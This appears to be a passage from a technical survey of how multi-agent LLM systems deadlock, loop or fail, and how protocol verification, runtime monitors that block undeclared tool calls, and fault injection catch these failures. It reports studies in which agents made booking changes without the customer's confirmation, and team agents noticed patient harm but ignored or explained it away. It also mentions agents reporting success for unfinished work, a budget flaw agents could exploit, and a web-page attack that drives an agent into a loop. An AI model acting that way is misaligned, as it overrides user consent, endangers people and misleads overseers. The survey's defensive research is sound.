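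5. If TLC finds a fault, the LLM receives the path that led to it and revises the agents' steps. TLC then checks the new version.
6. Once the protocol passes, each agent's steps go into its prompt. During the run, a monitor rejects any use of a lock, channel or message that the topology does not declare.

The branches in the third step make model checking possible for agents whose choices nobody can predict. TLC follows every branch under every order of events, so the result does not depend on which choice the LLM is likely to make.

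Xia, Li and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks with three to seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 to design the protocols. The protocols for 30 tasks (62.5%) passed TLC on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. First-attempt passes fell from 14 of the 16 easy tasks to 4 of the 16 hard ones.

All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers. Opus 4.6 reliably wrote a fixed locking order when it was designing for the whole group, which agents in the earlier experiments often failed to work out individually. The difficult cases combined messages with retries or branches. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts.

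One of these deadlocks took 97 steps to reach. Four researcher agents wrote sections of a survey paper, a data analyst made their figures, a reviewer checked the sections, and an editor assembled them. The analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. But the reviewer asked one researcher for a revision, and that researcher sent a new request to the analyst, which was no longer reading requests. The researcher was then waiting for figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

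These waits form a chain ending at an agent that has already finished, so searching the wait-for graph for cycles would miss the fault. TLC caught it because it treats any unfinished state with no next step as a deadlock. In the repaired version, the analyst accepted requests in any order and stayed until every researcher was done. A second repair fixed a similar early exit by the reviewer, and TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a fault.

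TLC checked every final protocol in under a minute, and most in under a second. But timeouts on drafts prompted five of the repair attempts, in which the LLM had to simplify the model or allow fewer messages in a channel. In a separate test of five hard tasks, one protocol timed out after five minutes even at the standard limit of three messages per channel.

Larger teams would be much harder to check. The tasks where agents share a codebase and use only locks had 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. Each extra agent and its lock multiplied the number of states by about eight. At that rate, a team of twenty would have more than a quintillion.

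### Running the verified protocols

Xia, Li and colleagues then had agents carry out the 48 tasks in simulation, under four arrangements:

- Monitored: agents have their verified steps in their prompts, and the monitor rejects undeclared operations.
- Prompts only: agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but the software checks only that a tool exists.
- Mediator: a program handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they cannot break the protocol.
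- Chat: agents share a chat room and have no locks or protocol.

They tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano with zero, one or two deliberately injected faults, and ran each combination three times. This makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that found a resource in use |
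| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The monitor rejected 1,354 operations in its 432 runs, about three per run. Some of these rejections could well have prevented deadlocks. For instance, if an agent sends a message under the wrong name, the recipient may wait forever for a message with the right name, but a rejection prompts the sender to correct the mistake.

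The mediator prevented more deadlocks, but its agents completed far fewer tasks because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. They often met most of their objectives and then stalled on the last few. Strict enforcement can therefore reduce the number of tasks completed when tools are unreliable.

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediator arrangements and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia, Li and colleagues credit the verified protocol with reducing the loss. But agents in the prompts-only arrangement also had instructions based on that protocol, so enforcement at run time probably explains more of the difference.

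None of the four arrangements used a protocol that had failed TLC, so comparing them cannot show how much verification helps. The researchers tested that in a separate experiment on 15 tasks, each with one protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed. All 270 runs used the monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols and 14.1% of runs with the verified ones, which would be 42 and 19 runs if each group had 135. Average completion was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with the verified ones.

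The 14.1% in this experiment and the 8.8% in the larger one are both for monitored agents with verified protocols, but the two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the lower figure does not show a further improvement. The smaller set was probably harder, because it included only tasks with a protocol that failed the check.

Injected faults widened the gap between protocols that passed verification and those that failed it. This makes sense because a failed tool call leads to a retry, which can send an extra message to an agent that has already finished. In one software-integration task, both versions completed everything when there were no faults. With two faults, the verified version still completed everything, while the version that failed verification averaged 70.8% completion.

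The failed version of that task also contained the deadlock from the earlier two-lock example. A developer held the repository and requested the build server, while a test runner did the reverse. The LLM repaired this by having each agent use only one of the locks. A checker shows that a deadlock is possible but not how often it will happen, and none of the nine runs of the failed version ended in deadlock or livelock. Its lower completion rate therefore had some other cause, perhaps a reviewer that stopped after three approvals.

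Across all 48 tasks, average completion for monitored GPT-5 mini agents fell from 94.8% without faults to 84.5% with two. Completion on the hardest tasks with two faults averaged 75.0%.

### Why verified protocols still fail

The monitor does not enforce the sequence of steps that TLC verifies. Suppose the verified protocol requires both the developer and the test agent to lock the repository first. The topology declares that each may use both locks. If the test agent ignores its prompt and locks the server first, the monitor will allow it, and the deadlock that TLC ruled out can occur. Xia, Li and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the monitored runs to agents departing from the protocol in this way.

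A monitor could close this gap by tracking where each agent is in its protocol. *Soteria* (2026) does this for an agent following a verified plan. In one example, the agent tried to skip a required check on an airline booking. The system blocked the call and returned the actions available at that point, and the agent then did the check. TraceFix does not have such a monitor yet. The monitor would need to let agents recover when tools fail, or their completion rate could be as poor as the mediator's.

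TraceFix checks only safety properties, so even perfect enforcement would not rule out livelock or starvation. If a reviewer rejects every draft, the agents always have a next step, so TLC finds no deadlock. TLC could check that the exchange eventually ends, but Xia, Li and colleagues decided against this because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting drafts. A developer willing to cap the number of rounds could include the cap in the model and check that the agents stop. The published failure rates combine deadlock with livelock, so they do not show how much of each remained.

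The checks also do not establish that the protocol does anything useful. A protocol in which every agent stopped immediately, without taking a lock or sending a message, would pass them all. The simulated runs are better evidence that the protocols were useful. But when the LLM simplified a slow model, it sometimes removed behavior that the task needed, and verification then covered less of the original task.

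Stale reads need a different model that records what each agent has read, such as the one in Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. TLC found stale reads and three other kinds of fault in models with two agents and at most four operations. Khan assumes that an agent's output depends only on what it has read, which is not true of a real LLM. The model can therefore show that a stale read is possible, but not whether a given agent would have acted differently if it had read the new value.

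### Deriving every agent's part from one description

In TraceFix, an LLM writes each agent's steps separately and TLC checks whether they are compatible. ZipperGen, the system presented in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), instead derives each agent's part from a single description of the whole exchange. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. ZipperGen's description is a text version of such a chart, with branches and loops.

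Suppose a planner agent writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, it sends the plan to a reviewer, who sends a critique to an orchestrator. Either way, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. In ZipperGen, the developer writes "planner sends plan to reviewer" as one line. ZipperGen turns that line into a send instruction for the planner and a matching receive instruction for the reviewer, so neither can exist without the other.

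Branches need an extra message because the executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. The orchestrator then receives the result without knowing whether a critique is still to come. In ZipperGen, one agent owns each branch or loop and announces its decision to every other agent involved. In this example, the planner tells the orchestrator whether there will be a review, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait for a critique before reading the result.

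Loops work the same way. Each time around, the owner tells the others whether to continue or leave. This would have prevented the deadlock in the survey paper, because the data analyst would have stayed until the owner of the revision loop announced that it was over.

Bollig and colleagues prove two results, which they checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs:

- If the announcements are left out, the complete runs of the separate agents are exactly those that the original description allows.
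- Any partial run of the agents can continue to a complete one. This is their definition of deadlock freedom.

The difficult part of the proof is that agents do not move from one stage to the next together. The executor may start the second stage while the reviewer is still in the first. The main lemma shows that the agents can always complete the first stage in a way that fits whatever some of them have already done in the second. Applying the lemma to each part of the description in turn extends the proof to the whole workflow.

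The guarantee holds even when the LLMs give wrong answers, but it requires every model call, tool call and human action to return a value of the declared type, such as text or a yes-or-no verdict. If a call never returns, the agents waiting for its result wait indefinitely, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. They also assume that every loop ends. In their medical example, two LLMs exchange opinions on a diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds, which the developer has to set.

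The proofs cover messages, but not locks or files that an agent uses inside an action. If a developer agent and a test agent each lock the repository and the server inside a single tool call, but in opposite orders, the two calls may wait for each other forever. ZipperGen would not detect this deadlock because it treats the inside of a call as a black box.

In return for the guarantee, an agent can consult another agent only if the description includes that exchange, and it must read messages in the order the description gives, even if a later one has already arrived. Each decision also requires up to one announcement per other agent.

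ZipperGen can restore some flexibility by having an LLM write a new workflow during the run. The system rejects invalid workflows and derives the agents' parts from valid ones, with the same guarantee. Bollig and colleagues tested this on a small arithmetic problem divided among three calculator agents. Six models had ten runs each, with up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow. Three models, including GPT-4o mini, never wrote one. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in every run, but four of its ten answers were wrong because they misapplied a rule about dividing by zero.

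All 28 workflows that the system accepted ran to the end, and 22 gave the right answer. The models are old, and newer ones might raise both numbers. The paper does not compare task completion or deadlock rates with those of other ways of organizing agents, so the practical drawbacks of ZipperGen's restrictions are unknown.

### Session types and Concordat

Session types are a related method from programming-language research. A session type lists the messages that a program may send and receive, in order, so that a compiler can check the program against it. With multiparty session types, developers write one global type and derive a local type for each participant. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that participants that match their types cannot deadlock and satisfy a liveness property. This guarantee is stronger than ZipperGen's,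 but some global types have no valid local types. ZipperGen avoids this problem by adding announcements, which let it derive the agents' parts from any well-typed workflow.

Changing one participant can undo a protocol's guarantee against deadlock. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes two clients that send updates to a program that combines them. If a developer changes only the combining program so that it no longer accepts updates from one client, the system can deadlock.

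A compiler can check an ordinary program against its type but can't check what an LLM will do, so *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces an agent's protocol while the agent runs. A developer lists the agent's possible states and the tools it may use in each. For example, a refund agent can at first only verify the customer's identity. It can then propose a refund, and after that it can only ask a person for approval. At each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and rejects any other call before it takes effect.

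When a developer defines an agent, Concordat checks that every state can be reached and has some path to a permitted ending, so the agent's protocol has no dead ends. The agent may still not finish, because the model may keep choosing lookups, a tool may fail, or a person may never respond to a request for approval.

Sikaroudi tested the method on 50 simulated airline tasks, in which the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first refused to confirm, saying things like "just do it". Standard agents made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. Concordat agents made none, which follows from the design because Concordat and the evaluation used the same test for a "yes". The test was also crude and would accept "yes, but not that one".

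With GPT-4.1, Concordat agents passed 22 of 50 tasks and standard agents passed 20. With Haiku, Concordat agents passed 105 of 128 runs and standard agents passed 112. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had transferred the reluctant customer to a person. Many of the standard agents' violations were silent failures. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change because the bookings ended up as expected.

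When one agent hands work to another, Concordat subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing work over. Sikaroudi has since corrected this.

Concordat checks each agent's protocol separately, so it does not prevent deadlock between agents. Suppose a developer agent locks the repository, then the server, then releases both, while a test agent takes the same locks in the opposite order. Neither protocol has a dead end, so Concordat would accept both, but together the agents could still reach state 4. Sikaroudi proposes deriving several agents' protocols from one global description, as ZipperGen does, but leaves this to future work.

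## Monitoring who talks to whom in a running system

A monitor that records what each agent holds and is waiting for can detect a deadlock like the one between the developer and test agents as it happens. Unlike a model checker, a monitor covers only the runs that take place. But it needs no formal model, and it still works when agents decide during the run whom to call.

### What a trace has to record

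A trace is the linked record of the calls and messages in one run. It consists of spans, which are timed units such as one model call or one agent's work on a task. Each span names the span that started it, so a program can reconstruct who called whom. To make coordination faults visible, the trace also needs to record:

- the role of each agent, its task and the parent task
- the depth of the task, and the fan-out, which is the number of sub-agents that one agent starts
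- every lock that an agent requests, gets or releases
- the version of each shared item that an agent reads or writes, with a fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents)
- whether the agent is working, waiting or finished, and what it is waiting for

Suppose an orchestrator, O, directs a team of agents adding discounts to an online shop. Agent A writes the checkout code, B manages the database, and C writes a help page about prices.

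| Time | Agent | Task (parent) | Depth | Event |
| -: | :- | :- | -: | :- |
| 0 s | O | 1 (none) | 0 | Starts A and C, and waits for both |
| 3 s | A | 2 (1) | 1 | Locks the database layout |
| 5 s | C | 3 (1) | 1 | Reads the price list, version 3 |
| 9 s | A | 2 (1) | 1 | Writes the price list, version 4 |
| 14 s | A | 2 (1) | 1 | Asks B for a discount column, and waits |
| 20 s | B | 4 (2) | 2 | Requests the lock on the database layout, and waits |
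| 26 s | C | 3 (1) | 1 | Writes the help page and reports success |

The calls O → A, O → C and A → B form a tree, so nothing looks wrong. To get the wait-for graph, a program draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it needs. O is waiting for A, and A is waiting for B. B is waiting for a lock that A took at 3 seconds and never released, which adds the arrow B → A. A and B are deadlocked, and O is stuck waiting for A. A record of calls alone wouldn't show this deadlock, and neither would a record of locks alone, because A isn't waiting for a lock.

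The version numbers show a second fault. C read version 3 of the price list, A replaced it four seconds later, and C then wrote its page from the old version. This stale read may be harmless if the page doesn't mention the price that changed.

The software that runs the tools should record all this, because models can get details such as version numbers wrong, as Zheng and colleagues found. Even good software misses some events. If B runs a script that waits internally for a database lock, the trace may contain only a long tool call.

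### Four alarms

A cycle among waiting agents is the strongest warning. Whenever an agent starts to wait, the monitor follows the arrows from it and reports a deadlock if they lead back to the same agent, provided that every agent on the way needs the thing it is waiting for. Like probes, this search misses agents that keep checking a mailbox. It also misses an agent waiting for one that has already finished, as happened in TraceFix's survey-paper task, so the monitor should report such waits separately. Late records can cause false alarms. If A gives up on B and releases the lock at 21 seconds, but the record arrives at 25, the monitor will find a cycle that no longer exists. Checking again a few seconds later would remove most of these alarms.

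When a worker and a reviewer keep undoing each other's changes, the file's version number keeps rising but its fingerprint alternates between two values. The monitor can detect this by counting how often a file returns to earlier contents. It will miss the loop if the worker rewrites its code differently each time, or if the file contains a timestamp. It will raise a false alarm when an agent switches a setting off for a test and then on again. Waiting for three or four repeats avoids most such alarms but lets a real loop run longer.

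If every request starts a new copy of an agent, the delegation depth keeps growing, and the monitor can warn when it exceeds the greatest depth in past successful runs. A handoff doesn't add a level, so three agents can pass a complaint around forever at depth 1, and the monitor will miss the loop unless the trace also counts handoffs. An orchestrator that starts 500 sub-agents directly also stays at depth 1, so the monitor needs to track fan-out, the number of sub-agents each agent starts directly. A legitimate job that is unusually deep, such as one that divides a large repository into folders, files and functions, is likely to cause a false alarm.

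The last alarm compares token use with progress, for example by counting the tokens used since a task was last closed or a new test last passed. It would stop many runaway loops, but it could also interrupt an agent that reads for an hour before writing anything. Slow loops can run for a long time before triggering it. A limit of 50,000 tokens would have taken more than a week to stop Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation. Deadlocks never trigger this alarm, so the monitor also needs a time limit. It needs a good measure of progress too. Cursor's leaderless agents made many small, safe changes, and counting commits would have made them look productive.

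A lost update may trigger none of these alarms, because no agent is stuck and the second write looks like progress. It would be visible only in the version records.

### A monitor that intervenes

*DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for teams of agents with no fixed roles or workflow. The agents exchange events, such as a task or a partial result. An agent that receives an event can act on it, keep it for later, forward it or discard it. The monitor represents this activity as a Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG), with a node for each event and each period in which an agent is active. Arrows run from each active period to the events it produced, and from each event to the active period it triggered.

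Before the system delivers a new event, it checks the graph for seven patterns:

- An agent submits the final answer while work remains.
- All the work is done, but no agent submits an answer.
- An event has no recipient.
- Work remains, but no agent becomes active for a set time.
- Agents keep forwarding an event without acting on it.
- One agent receives results that come from unrelated tasks.
- Two agents solve the same part of the problem.

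When it finds one, it adds a warning to the event, sends the event back or creates a new one.

DIG's fourth pattern tests for deadlock with a timer instead of searching for cycles, so it covers any stall of the whole team but doesn't identify which agents are waiting for each other. It would miss a deadlock between two agents while a third kept working. The forwarding rule would catch a complaint that billing and support pass back and forth unchanged. But if each agent writes a new request instead, DIG treats every request as a new event and restarts the count. The graph has no nodes for locks or file versions, so it would not show that C used an old price list.

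Yang and colleagues tested DIG on jobs that agents had to split up, process and merge. An agent could process only pieces below a certain size. The error was the share of the work missing from the final answer, plus any excess from duplicated work. They ran each of ten settings ten times with DIG and ten times without, and the table shows six of those settings. The normal load equals the team's combined capacity, and *p* is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if DIG made no difference.

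| Team and load | Error without DIG | Error with DIG | *p* |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Four equal agents, normal | 8.3% | 2.5% | 0.12 |
| Four equal agents, double | 68.8% | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Four unequal agents, double | 73.5% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| Six equal agents, normal | 10.0% | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| Six equal agents, double | 85.0% | 77.5% | 0.004 |
| Six unequal agents, double | 84.7% | 56.8% | 0.06 |

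The largest relative reduction, 83% for six equal agents at normal load, is weak evidence because a single bad run could account for all of it. The published averages and spreads would fit ten runs without DIG in which eight were perfect, one had an error of 1/6 and one had an error of 5/6, and ten runs with DIG in which nine were perfect and one had an error of 1/6.

The reduction was statistically significant in only three of the ten settings. All three had a double load, and with DIG more than half of the work was still missing or duplicated. Only the result with *p* = 0.004 would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

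DIG also increased the number of failures detected, from 2.6 to 9.1 per run for four equal agents with a double load. It kept agents working on jobs they would otherwise have submitted unfinished, which gave them more opportunities to fail. The number of detected failures is therefore a poor measure of how well a team is doing.

The experiment tested whether the interventions helped, but not how many alarms were correct. The researchers also compared DIG with an LLM judge that read the graph at intervals, but reported example timelines instead of error rates. In a single trial, a team of 20 agents produced a valid answer within 70 seconds with DIG and none within 120 seconds without it.

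### Using the graph to diagnose a failure

A graph recovered from a trace may also help explain a failure afterwards. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MAScope, a two-stage tool.

In MAScope's first stage, a model reads the trace and lists the relations between agents, such as one directing another or using its work. The model must cite messages as evidence, and ordinary code checks the citations. MAScope then assigns the team one of four topologies: a layered pipeline, a hub with workers, a group of peers, or a shared pool of messages.

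In the second stage, a model diagnoses the failure using Cemri and colleagues' fourteen categories. It receives the trace, the topology, the rate of each failure in earlier traces with that topology, and a short description of typical problems.

In one of the traces, a reviewer asks that a file-transfer tool handle interrupted transfers. The tester instead adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them. The pattern of messages looks normal, so the graph alone would not reveal the fault. But telling the judge that the team shares a message pool gives it a reason to check whether the tester acted on the reviewer's request, which the tester could read.

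The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the fourteen categories, so rare failures count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The table gives the results on 851 traces.

| What the judge received | gpt-mini | gpt-5.4 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Trace only | 0.173 | 0.372 |
| Trace and context for the recovered topology | 0.346 | not reported |
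| Trace and context for the true topology | 0.350 | 0.399 |

The headline comparison, 0.346 against 0.372, is between a cheap model with extra context and a stronger model without it. The extra context doubled gpt-mini's score but raised gpt-5.4's by only 0.027. The main benefit may be lower cost. For 1,000 traces from one system, Liu and colleagues project that gpt-mini with MAScope would cost about 6% as much as gpt-5.4. All these scores are low. A judge with a precision and recall of 0.35 in every category would be wrong about roughly two of every three failures it reported.

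The gain may not come from the topology itself. Each of the three frameworks in the 851 traces had only one topology, so all the layered traces came from ChatDev and all the shared-pool traces from MetaGPT. The failure rates in the judge's prompt may therefore reflect how those frameworks tend to fail. On a separate set of traces with injected faults, gpt-mini gained only 0.017. Recovering the topology was also harder without clues from the framework. Accuracy was 93.8% on the original traces and 76.5% on traces from a single framework with all four topologies.

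MAScope would not identify the deadlock between A and B as a deadlock, because the fourteen categories do not include one.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A monitor can learn how a system usually behaves instead of testing for specific faults. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) logs when each agent starts and finishes, its model calls and its tool use. It trains a small neural network on more than 2,000 normal runs of an application to compress each log and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests something unusual has happened. One version uses measurements such as running time and token counts, another uses the text of the model's replies, and a third combines them.

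The combined version took 0.057 seconds on average to score a log, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that used an LLM. This is fast enough for live monitoring, but these times don't measure the delay between a fault and its detection.

On test sets in which half the runs had a fault, the combined version had an average F1 of 0.754. It detected 77% of the faulty runs and raised false alarms on 27% of the normal ones. Faults usually affect far fewer than half of runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the same rates would give 38 correct alarms and 254 false ones. A second stage, in which an LLM reviews each alarm, cut the false-alarm rate by about 60%, which would still leave about 100 false alarms.

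The faults were hallucinations, bias and several kinds of attack, so the averages do not measure how well LumiMAS detects coordination failures. One attack did resemble a runaway loop, in which web pages led an agent to follow link after link. The combined version scored 0.941 on this attack, while LogBERT, an existing method that uses only the sequence of events in a log, scored 0.960. An LLM judge scored 0.681 and raised false alarms on 87% of the normal runs. Simple event records may therefore be enough to detect some loops.

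A deadlock might also stand out, because agents would start and never finish. Lost updates are harder to detect, because the network would treat them as normal if they were already common in the runs it learned from. Solomon and colleagues also found that some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool, require retraining.

### Whether the topology predicts trouble

If some topologies were reliably more fragile than others, developers could avoid trouble before running any agents. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proposed a way to calculate this. They start with a matrix *P*, in which each row shows how an agent's influence is divided among the agents it sends messages to. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

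*M* = *I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + … = (*I* − γ*P*)^(−1)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents each agent's influence on itself. With γ = 0.9, each extra step along a path reduces its weight by 10%. This sum is called the successor representation.

Parks and Alharthi derive three numbers from *M*. The spectral radius (the size of *M*'s largest eigenvalue) should predict how errors build up. The condition number (the ratio between the most and the least that *M* can stretch an input) should predict sensitivity to a disturbance. The spectral gap (the difference in size between the two largest eigenvalues) should predict how quickly agents agree.

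The test of these predictions used Qwen2.5-7B on a task in which agents updated a small record twelve times, with 100 trials per topology. In the chain, one agent handled each step. In the star, four agents made proposals and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticized one another's proposals and voted.

| Topology | Spectral radius | Accumulated error | Condition number | Effect of a disturbance |
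| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 9.95 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 13.00 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 28.61 | 444 |

The condition number ranked the topologies correctly, for a rank correlation of +1.0. The spectral gap managed +0.5. The spectral radius was wrong, with a reported correlation of −1.0, since the chain should have had the smallest error and had the largest. (The mesh and the star tie on this measure, and the usual treatment of ties gives −0.87.)

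Even the perfect score is very weak evidence. Three topologies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The order also depends on the chain being less sensitive than the mesh, and the difference between them (238 against 247) is only about a third of its standard error. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three ranks have essentially no statistical power.

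Parks and Alharthi explain the chain's large error by its lack of averaging. Random mistakes partly cancel when a team combines four proposals, which should halve the error. This is plausible, and the star and mesh had a little over half of the chain's error. But Parks and Alharthi developed the formula for this effect to account for these same results, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The star and mesh also used several model calls per step where the chain used one, and the extra computation might have helped regardless of topology.

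In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) pushed one agent toward or against a value, such as national security, and measured how far the team's final answers moved. They covered 144 combinations of value, topology and the affected agent's position. They also tried to predict the shift with a simple formula based on how easily the agents were swayed on that value, what share of the final answers the affected agent could reach, and how many other agents fed into that agent.

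The formula explained 12% of the variation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the results in the mesh but −0.23 in the star. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, and a better formula might explain more. Within a given topology, a disturbance had more effect when it started with an agent that could reach more of the final answers.

Both studies measure how errors or opinions spread, not deadlocks or lost updates. The delegation graph can rule out some of these failures, but it can't show how often a possible one will happen. In the dining-philosophers experiments, deadlock rates varied widely between models under the same rules.

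### Why agents' own reports are not enough

Developers could skip much of this recording if agents reliably noticed and reported problems themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams do this less than an agent working alone. In its experiment, either one agent or a manager agent with eight coders, all running the same model, wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

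The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The share was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and about 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models.

To find out why, the researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed harm sometimes ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility.

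Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, so the behaviors statistically explain 84% of it. This does not prove they caused the gap. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

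The results still give good reason not to treat agents' reports as a substitute for monitoring. Eight coders can each report truthfully that their own part works, even though the complete program sends sick patients home. A monitor could check the trace for a test of the whole program after the last change, and raise an alarm if there isn't one.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably solve this problem. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This suggests sending alarms to one agent or person with the authority to act. DIG instead broadcasts a message to every agent when a team stalls.

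### Monitoring across organizations

A monitor also needs access to every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers of deployment. In the first, one organization governs all the agents. In the second, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

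Reid and colleagues advise organizations to identify a system's tier, choose suitable controls, keep governing the system after deployment, and recognize where their own control ends. They warn that some failures arise between agents, beyond any single organization's controls.

How much a trace can cover depends on who runs the agents. An organization that runs every agent can record all the calls, locks and versions in one place. Companies that share an environment would have to agree on common task numbers and on which records to exchange. They could use the Chandy, Misra and Haas probes to search for deadlocks without pooling their traces. On the open internet, a company may have no record of what happens after its purchasing agent sends a question to an unknown seller. The company can still measure how long its agent has waited and how much the agent has spent, and stop the agent when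 either reaches a limit.

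## Fault injection: breaking the system on purpose

A monitor that raises no alarm may be watching a healthy system or missing a fault. To find out which, developers can cause a fault on purpose and see how the system responds. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it to a whole service. It also makes rare faults easy to study. If a worker crashes while holding a lock in one of every 10,000 jobs, a test can make it crash that way every time. The test shows how well the system handles the fault, but not how often the fault occurs.

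### How a test works

1. Choose a boundary where the fault will enter: a message between agents, a model call, a tool call, or a shared store such as a database.
2. Inject one fault there, such as a delay, a loss, a duplicate, a change of order, corrupted content or a crash.
3. Confirm from the trace that the fault took effect.
4. Compare the run with a matched one that has the same task, models and settings, and passes through the same injection software with the fault switched off.

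The third step can change the result considerably. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that injected faults into tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Across 450 runs with faults switched on, the average task score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In 55 of those runs no fault fired, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the drop to 67%.

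Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of injected faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes in public MCP projects. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, and 91% were permanent, so retrying the same call could not help. Developers are more likely to report faults that persist, so the researchers treat this mix as a stress test rather than a sample of normal operation.

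### A worker that crashes while holding a lock

Some of Cursor's agents failed while holding the lock on their shared task file. Suppose agent A has to add a discount column to a shop's database. It locks the database layout, adds the column, marks the task complete and releases the lock, which agent B is waiting for. To check how the system handles a failure like Cursor's, the test stops A's program at a chosen point.

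| When A stops | What A leaves behind | What a sound system does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| After taking the lock | A held lock and no column | Frees the lock after a time limit and reassigns the task |
| After adding the column | A held lock, a new column and an open task | Frees the lock, finds the column and closes the task without repeating it |
| After marking the task complete | A held lock and a finished task | Frees the lock and repeats nothing |
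| Before adding the column, but A resumes after the lock has expired | A write that arrives while B holds the lock | Rejects A's late write |

The system can reject the late write by numbering each grant of the lock. If A had grant 7 and B now has grant 8, the database rejects any write labeled 7. Without this check, a time limit on locks could keep the team from getting stuck but cause a lost update.

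The test should measure how long B waits, how many times the column change runs, whether the task list matches the database, and whether any agent reports success for unfinished work. It should read the database directly, because the agents' records may be wrong. Measuring only whether the team finishes would miss a duplicated action.

Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, part of the manual for an agent orchestrator, describes a tool for testing recovery when an agent dies mid-task, a provider limits requests, a file disappears or a disk fills up. AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* advises running fault-injection experiments at least monthly. It also recommends writing down the acceptable degradation and recovery time beforehand.

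### Avoiding a repeat is not the same as recovering

A crash just after A adds the column is the hardest case, because the action has taken effect but the task list doesn't show it. Xu (2026) tested crashes like this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. An action is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. One way to make an action idempotent is to give it a fixed ID, so that the database can ignore a second request with that ID.

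Xu's full system used such IDs, recorded each action before starting it, and checked the target database after a crash to find out what had happened. Xu compared it with simpler systems, using a separate record in the target to count what each had done. The table gives the results for cases in which Xu could confirm the fault. The numbers were the same on Windows and Linux.

| System | Actions repeated after a crash or a duplicate request | Outcome unknown after a crash that followed the action |
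| :- | -: | -: |
| No lasting record of actions and no protection from repeats | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full system without the check after a crash | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

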